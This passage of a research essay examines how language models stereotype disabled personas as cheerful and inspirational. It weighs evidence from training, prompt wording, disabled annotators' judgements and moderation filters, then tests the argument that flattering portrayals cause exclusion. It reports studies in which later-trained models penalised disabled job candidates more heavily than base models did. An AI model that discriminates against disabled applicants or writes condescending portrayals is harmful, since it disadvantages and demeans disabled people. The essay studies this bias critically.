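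Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strengthened internal patterns associated with words such as "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened those associated with "enthusiastic". This doesn't show how the model writes as someone else, since a subdued assistant can still invent a cheerful character.

Even where later training adds cheer, it can't by itself explain the gap between disabled and generic personas. Suppose that, before this training, a blind persona's posts average 0.2 on VADER's scale and a generic persona's average 0.5. If training adds 0.4 to both, they rise to 0.6 and 0.9. Both now sound happy, but the gap is still 0.3, and the increase wouldn't make one persona write about hiking and the other about advocacy. A general push towards cheer also doesn't explain why finished models answered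 practical questions less positively when the questions mentioned disability, as Panda and colleagues found.

Training can create or widen a gap only if it affects disability differently from other topics. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found such a difference in hiring decisions. They compared ten models with their base versions. Later training increased the models' preference for female and Black candidates about fivefold, but made the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. Their figures imply that the base versions chose disabled candidates about 3% less often than otherwise identical nondisabled ones, and that the models with later training chose them about 8% less often. In earlier experiments, human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

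This result needs careful interpretation, because the same training made the models three to four and a half times as responsive to qualifications. It seems to have amplified their responses to almost everything in a candidate's profile, including slight leanings the base models already had.

Wang, Shen and Thaler also examined 110,295 safety-related training examples for Olmo 3, whose developers publish their data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. Examples that supported a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. If developers had deliberately taught this model to speak well of disabled people, there would probably be more such examples. Other companies may have used different data.

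A general tendency to end on a pleasant note could produce the story of challenge, growth and acceptance without any training specific to disability. If a prompt makes blindness the subject, the model draws on existing text about blindness for the hardship, and the pleasant ending turns that hardship into growth. A generic persona who has spent the day doing laundry and cooking pasta has no hardship to resolve, so the same tendency doesn't produce a story of growth.

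### What the prompt contributes

A prompt that names only a disability encourages a model to write a post about disability. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the wording of persona prompts matters. It had five open models from 2024 and 2025 write self-descriptions as people of 15 combinations of race and gender. Some prompts assigned a label directly, such as "You are a Hispanic woman". Others used only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". In prompts written as interviews, an interviewer asked about the person's race and gender, the person answered, and the model continued the conversation.

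In all five models, names and interviews produced fewer of the words that set marked groups apart from white and male personas. For example, fewer Black personas described themselves with words such as "resilience" and "strength". The self-descriptions also became more varied in most of the models.

The prompt's wording had an especially large effect on which language OLMo 2 32B used. All the prompts were in English, but the model wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in another language when the prompt directly assigned a Hispanic identity, and none when an interview gave the same information. The way a prompt introduces an identity can therefore matter as much as whether it mentions one.

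The study did not cover disability, and its use of surnames wouldn't transfer, because a surname doesn't suggest that someone is deaf in the way it may suggest that someone is Hispanic. The same problem limits a test by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, which used names only for race and gender. In that test, names such as Darnell Pierre often produced answers closer to Black people's own than the label "a Black man" did. An interview could still mention deafness, and a profile could include it among other facts.

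Giving a model other facts about a disabled person may not be enough to stop it from stereotyping them. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026), Park, Beltran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play four characters who worked on a group task. The characters had names, ages and other traits, and one was autistic. In interviews after the 120 simulations, the model tended to describe the autistic character as struggling and the others as responsible for accommodating that character. The team did not run a version without the personal details, so the details may have weakened the stereotype without removing it.

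The source of the details may also matter. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that more detailed and realistic profiles brought simulated personalities closer to those of real people. Yet in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, personas became more positive when the model wrote more of the detail. These results are compatible, because a model that invents a biography can fill it with the same clichés it would have put in the post.

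Telling a model not to dwell on an identity may do little. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson took a prompt about holidays and added a reminder that being a Black woman was "only one part of your identity", but the answers hardly changed.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could combine these comparisons in one experiment using OLMo, because its developers publish the training data and the model versions from each stage. The experiment would use three versions (the base model, the one trained on example answers and the final one) and four personas: a blind person, a left-handed person, a nurse and simply "a person".

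Each persona would appear in three kinds of prompt: a label, an interview and a profile based on a real person. The profile would give details such as age, home town and family but leave out job and hobbies, so the model would still have to choose whether to write about those. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so every version would continue the same opening lines of a social media post. With 300 posts for each of the 36 combinations, the percentages would be accurate to within about six points.

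The team would also need introductions written by blind people, and others by sighted people pretending to be blind. If outsiders' writing is the cause, the introductions the base model writes as a blind person should already resemble those by the sighted pretenders. Training that model further on blind people's posts should then reduce the resemblance. If learning to predict text causes the sameness, the base model's introductions should already vary less than those by blind people. If they become uniform only in later versions, later training is the more likely cause.

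If cheerful endings are more common in the final version of a model than in the base version, that would point to later training as the cause. If they increase equally for the blind person and the nurse, that would suggest a general habit, while a larger increase for the blind person would suggest that the training treats disability differently. The developers could check this by repeating the later training without the examples that mention disability.

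The left-handed persona would be the best test of the prompt, because few people write inspiring stories about being left-handed. If that persona also raises awareness of left-handedness instead of hiking, much of the effect comes from putting a label in the prompt.

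## How disabled people judge these portrayals, and where they disagree

Bombieri and colleagues called their models' disabled personas idealised without asking any disabled readers. Someone with depression might find Mixtral's remark about the resilience of the human spirit patronising, comforting or dull, and a z-score doesn't measure which. Other researchers have shown model-written text to disabled people, who often recognise the same stereotypes but disagree considerably about which sentences are harmful.

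### Stories from an early chatbot

For *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults. Twenty were blind and 19 had difficulty with mobility, but only two were deaf. The participants questioned a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, a Google dialogue model from 2022. Each conversation opened with a request such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job". The participants then asked follow-up questions and discussed the chatbot's answers.

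In one story, a man in a wheelchair can't cross the street because there is no ramp, so a little girl carries him across. In another, a man with no legs, tired of people laughing at him, becomes a comedian and earns enough to buy two new legs. In a third, a wheelchair user called Tom cheers while his friends play basketball. When the group asked why Tom wasn't playing, the chatbot had his friends tell him he couldn't because he was in a wheelchair. Participants objected that wheelchair basketball is a well-known sport.

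Participants rarely called such answers offensive or toxic. One said, "I'm not offended by it, I just don't think it's constructive". But they recognised inspiration porn in stories that praised disabled characters for everyday tasks or made them the best at their jobs for no stated reason. They also recognised the able-bodied saviour, a nondisabled character who solves a disabled person's problem. The saviours often picked people up or pushed their wheelchairs without asking, which reminded one wheelchair user of shoppers who move his chair out of their way in grocery stores. Another participant considered the saviour stories inspiration porn too, because a kind nondisabled person makes the disabled character's dreams come true.

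The chatbot's stories were much gloomier than the personas that Bombieri and colleagues collected from later models. Many characters were sad and lonely, and some became happy only when a magical being removed their disability. Many participants said they preferred positive stories, though they accepted sad ones if the events were realistic and the disability didn't cause the tragedy.

Participants wanted more detail about how a disabled character would do something. They also suggested training the model on material from disability organisations, and having it ask users which disability they had in mind and whether they wanted a realistic story. Gadiraju and colleagues caution that choosing the organisations could be controversial, because advocates don't all agree.

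In a follow-up survey, the team asked participants whether answers were toxic, hateful, insulting, false or stereotypical. Participants proposed 33 more terms, including "dehumanizing", "assumptive" and "relatable". The team used these terms and the discussions to write six questions for people who label text, including how accurately a statement represents people's lives and how much it objectifies disability.

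The focus groups don't show how common the stereotypes were, because the team did not count them. Participants also saw no stories about nondisabled characters for comparison, so some of the oddities, such as a little girl carrying a grown man across a street, may appear in the chatbot's stories about anyone. The moderators asked directly whether the chatbot was making assumptions, which encourages people to look for some. The groups do show that disabled people recognised these plots from their own lives and from the news, and that "offensive" was usually the wrong word for the plots.

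### How far annotators agree

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), all at Microsoft, turned judgements of this kind into a test for newer models in *DisaBench*. More than 100 disabled people took part in five workshops about how AI systems had failed them, and disabled contributors could veto any category of harm they didn't recognise. The final list has twelve categories, including stereotyping, erasure, and "pity and glorification".

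The team wrote 175 prompts, of which 81 were ordinary questions and 94 were meant to provoke a bad answer. Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, models from late 2024 and early 2025, each answered every prompt, giving 525 responses in total. Four annotators with experience of disability labelled the responses as harmful or safe. Two annotators judged each response without knowing which model had written it.

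The two annotators agreed on 382 responses and called 67 of these harmful, most often because of stereotyping. They disagreed on the other 143, or 27%.

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time even if they label at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

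The table shows two invented cases in which a pair of annotators label 100 responses and agree on 84 of them.

| | Each calls 50 harmful | Each calls 10 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 42 | 2 |
| Both say safe | 42 | 82 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

In the second case, the annotators flag ten responses each but have only two in common. Kappa is low because they disagree about which responses are harmful.

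In DisaBench, annotators gave the same label 73% of the time, but they called most responses safe, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 61%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.31. It was lowest for pity and glorification (0.09) and for erasure (0.18), the two categories closest to the complaints about inspiring personas and missing topics.

Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people really disagree about these harms. They reject vague instructions as the explanation because annotators who followed the same instructions agreed much more about physical harm and stereotyping. This is reasonable, though the instructions could have been clear about physical harm and unclear about pity. The disputed category also combines two opposite faults, pity and glorification, and an annotator who objects to pity may not mind glorification.

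The kappa of 0.09 for pity is also fragile, because it rests on only 33 responses to eleven prompts. It could arise if both annotators called the same two responses harmful and the same 21 safe, and disagreed on the other ten. If they had agreed that two of those ten were harmful, kappa would have been 0.34, above the study's average. The data therefore can't show that pity divides disabled people more than other harms do.

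Agreement may depend as much on who the annotators were as on the category. Overall kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, probably because some pairs of annotators had much more similar views than others. When all four rated the prompts themselves, each gave the highest ratings to the categories that matched their own disability. Some disagreements may therefore arise because one annotator knows something the other doesn't. The three authors also labelled responses, so the panel was not independent of the team that defined the harms.

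Other studies with more text or more readers also found low agreement. In *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024), nine trained students, at least three of them neurodivergent, labelled 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit. Three students judged each sentence, and their agreement was only 0.25 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two people.

Rizvi and colleagues then examined 100 of the most disputed sentences. Nearly half used medical terms or stereotypes, and how to judge many of them depended on who was writing. A stranger who calls someone "low-functioning" is ranking autistic people by their usefulness, but an autistic person asking for advice may use the same word about themselves. Knowing the author would settle some of these disputes, but not those about a model's persona, because those posts have no human author, autistic or not.

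Students who finished labelling soon after the training session agreed with the others more than students who took longer did. Similarly, the researchers who labelled hiring conversations for Phutane and colleagues reached good agreement only after discussing their differences. High agreement may show that annotators learned the same rule, not that disabled people in general would apply it.

Even people with the same kind of disability disagree about which sentences are ableist. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked 110 disabled people to mark ableist sentences in short stories by GPT-4o. Each person read about a character with their own kind of disability. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, ranged from 0.18 among people with reduced mobility to 0.40 among those with intellectual or learning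 disabilities. Readers agreed more about whole stories, and in five of the seven groups more than half considered them ableist. The researchers had kept only stories in which at least two of three trial readers found ableism, so the results don't show how often GPT-4o writes ableist stories.

In one portrayal, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the participants in the second part of the study called this sentence ableist because it treats an ordinary task as a feat. Most didn't object, but a writer would probably want to know if a sentence upset one in three blind readers.

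### What safety filters miss

Companies can't ask a panel of disabled people about every reply, so they rely on automatic filters, which rarely detect these harms. Kim and colleagues ran two filters on the DisaBench responses. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 1% of the responses that annotators had labelled harmful, and a hate-speech classifier caught 2%. Neither caught anything outside the stereotyping category.

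Phutane and colleagues tried four tools on their hiring conversations: OpenAI's moderation tool, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Perspective API and Detoxify. None of them flagged any conversation, and every score was below the threshold of 0.3. In 2020, Perspective had given a deaf person's plain statement about being deaf a toxicity score above that threshold, higher than the score it gave managers who doubted whether a blind man could teach. Perspective has changed since 2020.

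The filters worked as their designers intended. They look for insults, threats and hate, and a manager's remark that an applicant is inspiring contains none of these. A developer might still take a clean score as evidence that a model treats disabled people well.

Language models do better than these filters but still underrate the toxicity of insulting compliments. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, disabled people and models from 2024 rated the toxicity of social media comments on a scale from 1 to 10. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. They gave 8.40 to a comment that praised a blind person's fashion sense "even though you can't see", while Gemini gave it 2.60. These gaps were among the largest in the study, and only six or seven disabled people rated each comment on average. Both comments address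 a real person, which may make them more hurtful than the same words about an invented character.

### When a model explains ableism

In the same study, another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations of why a comment was ableist. They appreciated that the models recognised common insults and were brief, but found the explanations generic, clinical and judgmental. One called the models' approach "condemnation with no explanation". For a comment that someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, would never succeed in science, GPT-4's explanation was that it discourages the person and reinforces stereotypes. Another participant pointed out that plenty of people with dyscalculia do succeed, and that the useful question is what support would help.

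Two years later, a study by Smith and colleagues found that more disabled people preferred a model's explanations of ableist language than preferred human ones. In the second part of the study, more than 100 disabled people read two sets of notes on the same story, one by GPT-4o and one by the disabled readers from the first part. Each set marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and suggested a correction. Participants believed that an AI had written both. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's overall, 23.4% preferred the human set and 32.7% had no preference.

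The human set, though, combined comments from many readers. The team merged the comments, had GPT-4o draft summaries, and then edited these to restore the readers' own words. Participants complained that the result was wordy and that its corrections didn't always match its explanations, as one might expect from a text with so many authors. They praised GPT-4o for being clear and consistent. A fairer comparison would be between the model and one disabled writer with time to edit.

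The two studies are also easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest, because their participants did different tasks. In the 2024 study, participants judged models' short explanations and suggested improvements, but had no human explanation to compare them with. In the 2026 study, participants read longer notes with corrections and had to choose between them. A reader can find a model's writing cold and still prefer it to muddled writing, and some participants in the later study called GPT-4o's tone sterile.

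Some participants questioned the whole exercise. One from the Deaf community noticed that GPT-4o had removed a character's deafness from the story, and another objected to forcing everyone to use the same "acceptable" language. A participant with a mental health condition thought that softening such stories plays down people's struggles. Another said disabled people are "a lot more resilient than you're giving us credit for". Researchers count "resilient" as a sign of stereotyping when a model writes it, but this participant used it to reject what felt like overprotection.

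### Stories disabled people make with AI

When disabled people make their own stories with AI, they choose some of the same themes that appear in the models' portrayals. For *Creating Disability Story Videos with Generative AI*, Niu, Clements and Kim (2026) worked with nine young adults from a disability advocacy group in the United States, three of whom have an intellectual disability. Each participant made up a story, had ChatGPT write it as six scenes and told it what pictures to draw.

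Most of the stories were about barriers. A man with a walker can't get into a restaurant because of its stairs, a woman can't join her friend in a theatre balcony because there is no lift, and a wheelchair user can't board a train because the ramp is too steep. Five of the nine scripts included a call to action, such as "Accessibility is not optional". Three participants used their videos to thank people who had helped. One told of an autistic woman who overcomes her fear of driving, and another of a man with a visual impairment who studies for his high school certificate and imagines himself as a chief executive.

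Themes of advocacy, gratitude and personal growth therefore can't be inauthentic in themselves. But the study doesn't show that disabled people would choose these themes unprompted. The participants were campaigners, the instructions required a story about disability, and the researcher's example was about an Uber driver who couldn't take a wheelchair user. ChatGPT also wrote the scripts, so it may have introduced some of the slogans.

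The barrier stories still differ from the models' personas because they show specific obstacles, some of which remain at the end. The restaurant video closes with another shot of the stairs, and nobody learns a lesson from them.

Participants were often pleased with the pictures but complained about what the software assumed. It put a character with cerebral palsy in a wheelchair without being asked, and it gave a blind character dark glasses, which the participant who created him called a bias. LaMDA had overemphasized wheelchairs in the same way several years earlier. Participants welcomed help with spelling and structure but wanted to choose the story themselves, and one said that AI "should not take the person's voice".

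### Whose judgement should count?

The way researchers settle disagreements between annotators can greatly change the result. In DisaBench, a fifth person decided the 143 disputed cases and called 57 of them harmful, which gave an overall harm rate of 23.6%. The rate would have been 13% if the team had counted only the responses that both annotators called harmful, and 40% if it had counted every response that at least one of them called harmful. The fifth person was an expert in testing AI systems but had no experience of disability, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this person flagged fewer subtle harms. So someone without the experience that Kim and colleagues consider essential often had the deciding vote on pity and erasure.

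Rizvi and colleagues used a majority vote, which is simple but can overrule the person who knows most. For example, two wheelchair users could outvote a blind reader about a story whose main character is blind. Smith and colleagues instead included any phrase that at least two of the 15 to 18 readers in a group had marked for a similar reason. This is a good way to collect possible problems, but presenting the list as what disabled people think would be misleading.

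It helps to separate disputes about facts from disputes about tone. Wheelchair users either play basketball or they don't, so someone who knows the answer should prevail even if many others disagree. But whether Emily's sense of accomplishment is condescending depends on how readers take it, so the share of readers who object, and who they are, is more informative than a single verdict. Rizvi and colleagues publish every annotator's labels for this reason. Kim and colleagues withhold theirs to protect the annotators' privacy, which is understandable with a panel of four, but outsiders can't check who objected to what.

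These findings depend on who took part. Smith and colleagues recruited only people who had a university degree, which most disabled Americans don't have, and some training in diversity or disability. The DisaBench workshops drew on a network of disabled employees. People like these are more likely to have heard of inspiration porn and may notice it sooner. Views also vary between countries. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) report that disabled people in India explained ableist comments differently, and that some took them as compliments or responded by appealing to resilience.

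Disabled people can disagree with one another about these portrayals and still, as a group, notice more than nondisabled people do. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, disabled people rated ableist comments at 7.1 for toxicity on average, while nondisabled people rated them at 6.0.

How much agreement to require also depends on whom a text is for. If a blind man asks a model for an uplifting story about himself, he can decide whether it is patronising, and a panel should not overrule him. But when a company's model invents thousands of blind characters for people who never asked for them, and a third of blind readers find those characters condescending, the company has a reason to change them even if the other two thirds don't mind.

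## Does a flattering portrayal exclude? The argument premise by premise

A blind reader can find a cheerful persona condescending without suffering more than mild annoyance. Bombieri and colleagues make the larger claim that such portrayals reinforce disabled people's exclusion. "Exclusion" can mean at least three things here, and each requires different evidence.

Suppose a language model invents profiles of local people for a town's website. The sighted residents climb, bake and sell insurance, while the blind ones campaign for accessible streets and inspire their neighbours. The profiles include no blind climbers or insurance agents, which is exclusion by omission. The secretary of the climbing club reads them and never thinks of inviting Nadia, a blind neighbour who would enjoy climbing. This is exclusion by expectation, because the secretary assumes that Nadia won't take an ordinary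 role. If Nadia applies anyway and the club turns her down, that is exclusion by denial. It would also be exclusion by denial if an employer refused her a job or an agency refused her support.

A researcher can establish that models leave out disabled people's jobs by reading the profiles they generate. The premises about expectation and denial require evidence of what readers conclude from those profiles and what they then do, so the omission alone doesn't show that anyone is denied a job.

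### The causal argument

Someone who thinks that flattering portrayals cost disabled people jobs, leisure or support has to defend four premises:

1. Language models praise disabled people for their disability and leave out much of their ordinary lives.
2. Readers form expectations about disabled people from such texts.
3. These expectations are narrow, or they shift attention from barriers to attitude.
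4. Narrow expectations reduce disabled people's access to work, leisure or support.

Bombieri and colleagues come close to premise 3 when they warn that praising resilience can normalise the conditions that made it necessary, though they don't set the argument out like this.

The studies of models from 2023 to 2025 support a modest version of premise 1. Those models often tied praise to disability, and their disabled personas mentioned work less than disabled Reddit users did. But the personas still had hobbies, and newer models may behave differently.

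Newspapers portrayed disabled people in similar ways before chatbots existed. *The impact of supercrip representations on attitudes towards people with physical disabilities* (Crittenden, 2018) describes media scholar Beth Haller's analysis of 256 news stories, which found that most had a patronising or inspirational tone. Reporters used disabled people as sources for the upbeat stories but not for those about disability policy and rights. Many readers may therefore have formed their expectations long before they read a model's output, so the model's own effect is hard to isolate.

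### How readers respond to flattering generalisations

People are less wary of flattering generalisations than of insulting ones. Siy and Cheryan (2016) point out that norms against prejudice have made people express negative stereotypes less often, but have had little effect on positive ones. A positive stereotype can seem acceptable to say because it sounds like appreciation.

Kay, Day and colleagues (2013), in *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, tested these effects with fake newspaper articles about race. One article reported that Black people are better athletes than white people, and another that they are less intelligent. When students were asked whether their article contained bias, 12 of the 27 who had read about athletes said yes (44%), compared with 17 of the 23 who had read about intelligence (74%). In a second experiment, the insulting article put students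 in a worse mood than a neutral article about the seabed did, but the flattering one did not.

Two more experiments measured what people believed after reading. In one, students rated how much nature explains differences between Black and white people. In the other, adults rated how likely various men, two of them with stereotypically Black names, were to cheat or commit a crime. For this experiment, the insulting article said that Black people were more violent, rather than that they were less intelligent. Both scales ran from 1 to 9.

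| Article | Nature explains racial differences | The men with Black names would cheat or commit a crime |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering (athletic ability) | 6.04 | 5.27 |
| Insulting (intelligence or violence) | 4.88 | 4.49 |
| Neutral (the seabed) | 5.05 | 4.43 |

The flattering article did more harm than the insulting ones. Compared with the neutral article, it raised belief in natural differences by about 0.4 standard deviations and suspicion of the men by about 0.7. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary, and psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

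These experiments had only about 30 to 50 people per group, and several results were barely statistically significant, although Kay and colleagues repeated the finding about nature with new participants. The articles also cited leading scientific journals and stated the generalisation outright. A post about one cheerful blind woman does neither, so its readers would have to generalise for themselves.

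Readers seem to generalise from individual stories. Hammer and Stutts (2025) randomly assigned 246 people in the United States to read about disabled people who were thriving, disabled people who were struggling, or nondisabled people who were thriving. Stigma towards disabled people fell in the first group, rose in the second and did not change in the third. A few short descriptions were enough to shift views of disabled people in general, which supports premise 2. But the positive stories reduced stigma, which is a problem for the argument.

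None of these experiments was designed to test AI-written portrayals. Bombieri and colleagues tested no readers. Gadiraju and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both showed model-written stories to disabled people, but they asked what participants thought of the stories, not whether the stories changed what anyone expects of disabled people. The case for an effect on readers therefore rests on research about other kinds of text.

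### Warm but incompetent

The psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues argue that people judge social groups mainly by warmth and competence, and see most groups as having one but not the other. In *Disability Stereotypes and Biases*, Katie Wang cites research by Michelle Nario-Redmond that found people stereotype disabled people as warm but incompetent, a mixture psychologists call ambivalent. When people treat someone kindly but assume they are less capable, psychologists call it benevolent prejudice, and ableism can take this form.

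Praising someone's warmth can suggest that they are incompetent. In research on women at work, participants judged women described as warm and friendly to be less competent than men described the same way. Psychologists call this the innuendo effect, in which people draw conclusions from what a speaker's praise leaves out. A profile that calls a blind woman grateful and supportive but doesn't mention her job could invite the same inference.

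Models praise competence as well as warmth, however. A hiring manager who expects bug-free code from an autistic developer assumes great competence. This expectation is also narrow, but it could help the developer get an interview.

In the first of Wang's experiments, 166 sighted and 102 blind people read about Mary, a 22-year-old blind woman who travels with a white cane and asks a pedestrian for directions. In one version, the pedestrian grabs her arm without her consent and insists on taking her to her destination. In the other, he tells her to go home. Sighted participants considered the grabbing much more appropriate than the hostile reply, whereas blind participants considered both highly inappropriate. This difference between the groups explained about 9% of the variation in ratings left after accounting for the other effects.

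In the second experiment, 249 people also read Mary's response. She either went along with the pedestrian or said that she could handle herself and had only wanted directions. When she objected, participants rated her 1.5 points less warm on a seven-point scale if the pedestrian had grabbed her than if he had been hostile, apparently because they thought she was rejecting a kindness.

Wang estimated how much of this penalty came from people's approval of the help. Participants rated the grabbing 1.95 points more appropriate than the hostile reply, and each extra point went with a 0.33-point drop in Mary's warmth rating. Multiplying the two gives 0.64 points, or about 43% of the penalty. This calculation assumes that approval of the help caused the lower ratings of Mary, which the experiment didn't test separately.

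Other disabled people are also penalised for objecting to patronising help. In *Consequences of Confronting Patronizing Help for People with Disabilities* (2019), 368 people rated blind people and wheelchair users as ruder and less warm after they objected, and penalised the blind people more. *Consequences for disabled people who confront patronizing help* (Stueven, 2021) reports Wang's suggestion that blind people may seem more dependent. The penalty was similar for men and women.

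These experiments support the idea that benevolent expectations restrict people, because Mary is penalized for refusing a role that someone else chose for her. But the participants read about an incident in the street without first reading an inspirational story. The results therefore show that the expectations exist and have consequences, but not that flattering portrayals create them.

### Does praise distract readers from barriers?

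An inspirational story about a wheelchair user who stays good-humoured at the foot of a staircase might also make readers care less about ramps and lifts. Research on other groups makes this plausible. In some experiments, people who read about someone "poor but happy" judged society to be fairer. In others, women who read flattering generalisations about women became less interested in collective action for equality, while hostile generalisations made them more interested.

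Two direct tests involving disability found little sign of this. Researchers showed 296 people either inspiration porn or a control image, expecting inspiration porn to make society seem fairer and weaken support for disability policies. The results were mostly null, although people who saw inspiration porn dehumanised disabled people more.

That one positive result could be due to chance, because the researchers tested eight predictions. If there were no real effects and the eight measures were independent, there would be about a 34% chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold. The null results don't rule out small effects. With 148 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.33 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

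Crittenden predicted that stories about overcoming disability would improve attitudes to disabled people but weaken support for accessibility. Participants watched one of three short videos. One emphasised what participants shared with disabled people, one emphasised both similarities and differences, and one was a control. The videos had no overall effect on attitudes to disabled people, to helping them or to accessibility. This was an undergraduate thesis, but it tested the argument's prediction unusually directly.

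The reasoning behind Crittenden's prediction also raises a problem for replacing inspirational stories with ordinary ones. Crittenden describes experiments by Banfield and Dovidio in which white Americans were less likely to notice subtle discrimination against a Black job applicant, and less willing to protest, when they thought of Black and white people as sharing an identity. A story about a blind man who loves the same films as everyone else could therefore lead readers to like him but overlook the inaccessible cinema.

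### When inspirational stories improve attitudes

Other experiments have found benefits from positive and inspirational portrayals. *Disabling Prejudice* reports evidence that watching an amputee sprinter could improve attitudes to disabled people, mainly by changing how viewers felt. The researchers thought viewers might come to feel as if they knew the sprinter, which would make disabled people seem less like outsiders. The paper's documentary experiment used a comparison film about an athlete recovering from a non-disabling injury, to separate the effect of disability from that of a sporting comeback.

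In the laboratory, Paralympic footage has also improved nondisabled viewers' implicit attitudes, meaning the associations they make without deliberating. A review of 51 studies from 2001 to 2022 found that most attempts to reduce prejudice through information or indirect contact improved at least some measures.

The kind of admiration seems to matter. *Beyond the logo* reports that Jang and Kwak found that inspiration porn mainly led people to see disabled athletes as objects of pity and sympathy, while stories about their sporting achievements produced admiration and respect. Two portrayals with the same positive sentiment score could have quite different effects.

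A portrayal can also succeed with an audience without reducing prejudice. In an online experiment with 472 people, advertisements were more effective when they featured disabled people, partly because viewers found them moving. But viewers can feel uplifted and buy the product without thinking any differently about disabled people, which fits Young's complaint that inspiration porn serves the viewer.

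Charities have to choose between these approaches. The Behavioural Insights Team (2023) worked with the British disability charity Scope and disabled people to design seven messages for a trial. One called a disabled athlete "superhuman", and another emphasised everyday activities that disabled and nondisabled people share. Scope's *Changing attitudes towards disability* recommends raising disabled people's status and sharing personal experiences, and advises against asking people to imagine being disabled. This advice allows stories about impressive disabled people, provided the stories raise their status instead of inviting pity.

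These experiments count against the general claim that flattering portrayals worsen attitudes. They don't settle whether portrayals of only gratitude and resilience do so, because a thriving character or a sprinter gives readers evidence of ability. Hammer and Stutts showed a benefit of stories about thriving over stories about struggling. To test the argument about models, researchers would also need a group that reads about disabled people with jobs, hobbies and ordinary problems.

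### From expectations to decisions

A narrow expectation can lead to worse treatment even when it is complimentary. In a 2010 experiment, white participants played career advisers to several high-school students. One was struggling in class but excelled at sport, and was pictured as Black for half the participants and as white for the others. Men who strongly believed positive stereotypes about Black people advised the Black student to put sport first and the white student to put schoolwork first. Women did not show this pattern, and general dislike of Black people did not predict the advice.

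The advisers seem to have thought they were being helpful, although very few high-school athletes become professionals. An adviser who thinks of disabled people as natural advocates might similarly steer a disabled accountant towards a diversity committee and away from the work that leads to promotion. This is only an analogy, since the experiment was about race and used invented students.

The 41% drop in employers' positive responses shows that disabled people face discrimination in hiring, but not whether flattering stories contributed to the discrimination. Employers may expect too little because they have seldom worked with disabled people, or because their buildings make disabled people look less capable. In *The Influence of Accessibility on Perceptions of People with Disabilities*, Soetemans and Jackson start from the second possibility, that paternalism develops where conditions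 hide people's competence. If the only way into an office is by a staircase, colleagues will mostly see a wheelchair user being carried or waiting for help.

General attitudes are also an unreliable guide to particular decisions. *Ableism differs by disability, gender and social context* (2023) found that prejudice varied with the situation when 2,000 participants judged scenarios about matters such as employment and relationships. A manager might be happy to hire a deaf man but object to him dating her daughter. Crittenden also describes research on other groups in which a shared identity improved the majority's attitudes without making people more willing to share resources. This gap weakens the case for harm. It also weakens the case for benefit, because viewers who admire a Paralympian may still vote against paying for a lift.

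Each extra step also reduces the likely effect, as in Wang's calculation. Suppose that reading flattering posts shifts a manager's expectations by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that a shift of one standard deviation in expectations changes the manager's view of an applicant by 0.3 standard deviations, and that a shift of one standard deviation in that view changes the applicant's chances by 0.3 standard deviations. The effect on the applicant's chances is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations. A manager who would otherwise have hired 50 of every 100 disabled applicants would hire about 49.

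These numbers are invented, but an effect of this size would mean about 10,000 lost jobs per million applications, and it would be almost impossible to detect in an experiment with a few hundred people. The causal argument is therefore plausible at several points but unproven as a whole. The best evidence for it is about how compliments and benevolent prejudice work in general, and direct tests involving disability have had mixed results.

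### Could a flattering portrayal be wrong without causing harm?

A different argument doesn't depend on effects at all. It holds that some portrayals wrong disabled people even if no reader's attitude changes.

One version of the argument appeals to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should not treat others merely as a means. If a company publishes a story about a blind woman's courage only to make sighted customers feel grateful for their sight, it treats her merely as a means to that feeling. That would be disrespectful even if every customer then donated to a charity for blind people.

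In *Offensive Beneficence*, Cureton (2016) writes that disabled people often feel demeaned by helpers who are sincere, intend no insult and actually benefit them. Good intentions and good results therefore don't guarantee that an act is respectful, and the same could be true of praise.

One objection is that a model's characters don't exist, so nobody can use them as a means. But a portrayal can insult people it doesn't name. A joke about a stupid Irishman insults Irish people even though the man is imaginary, and a story that treats blindness as a source of inspiration can demean blind readers in the same way. On this view, whether the story wrongs blind people depends on what it conveys about them in general, and disabled readers disagree about that.

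The other version of the objection is that the model speaks for people. When a model writes "We blind people are stronger than you think" as a blind persona, it attributes to blind people a view that no blind person expressed in that post. A participant in Niu and colleagues' study made a similar point, saying that AI shouldn't take a person's voice.

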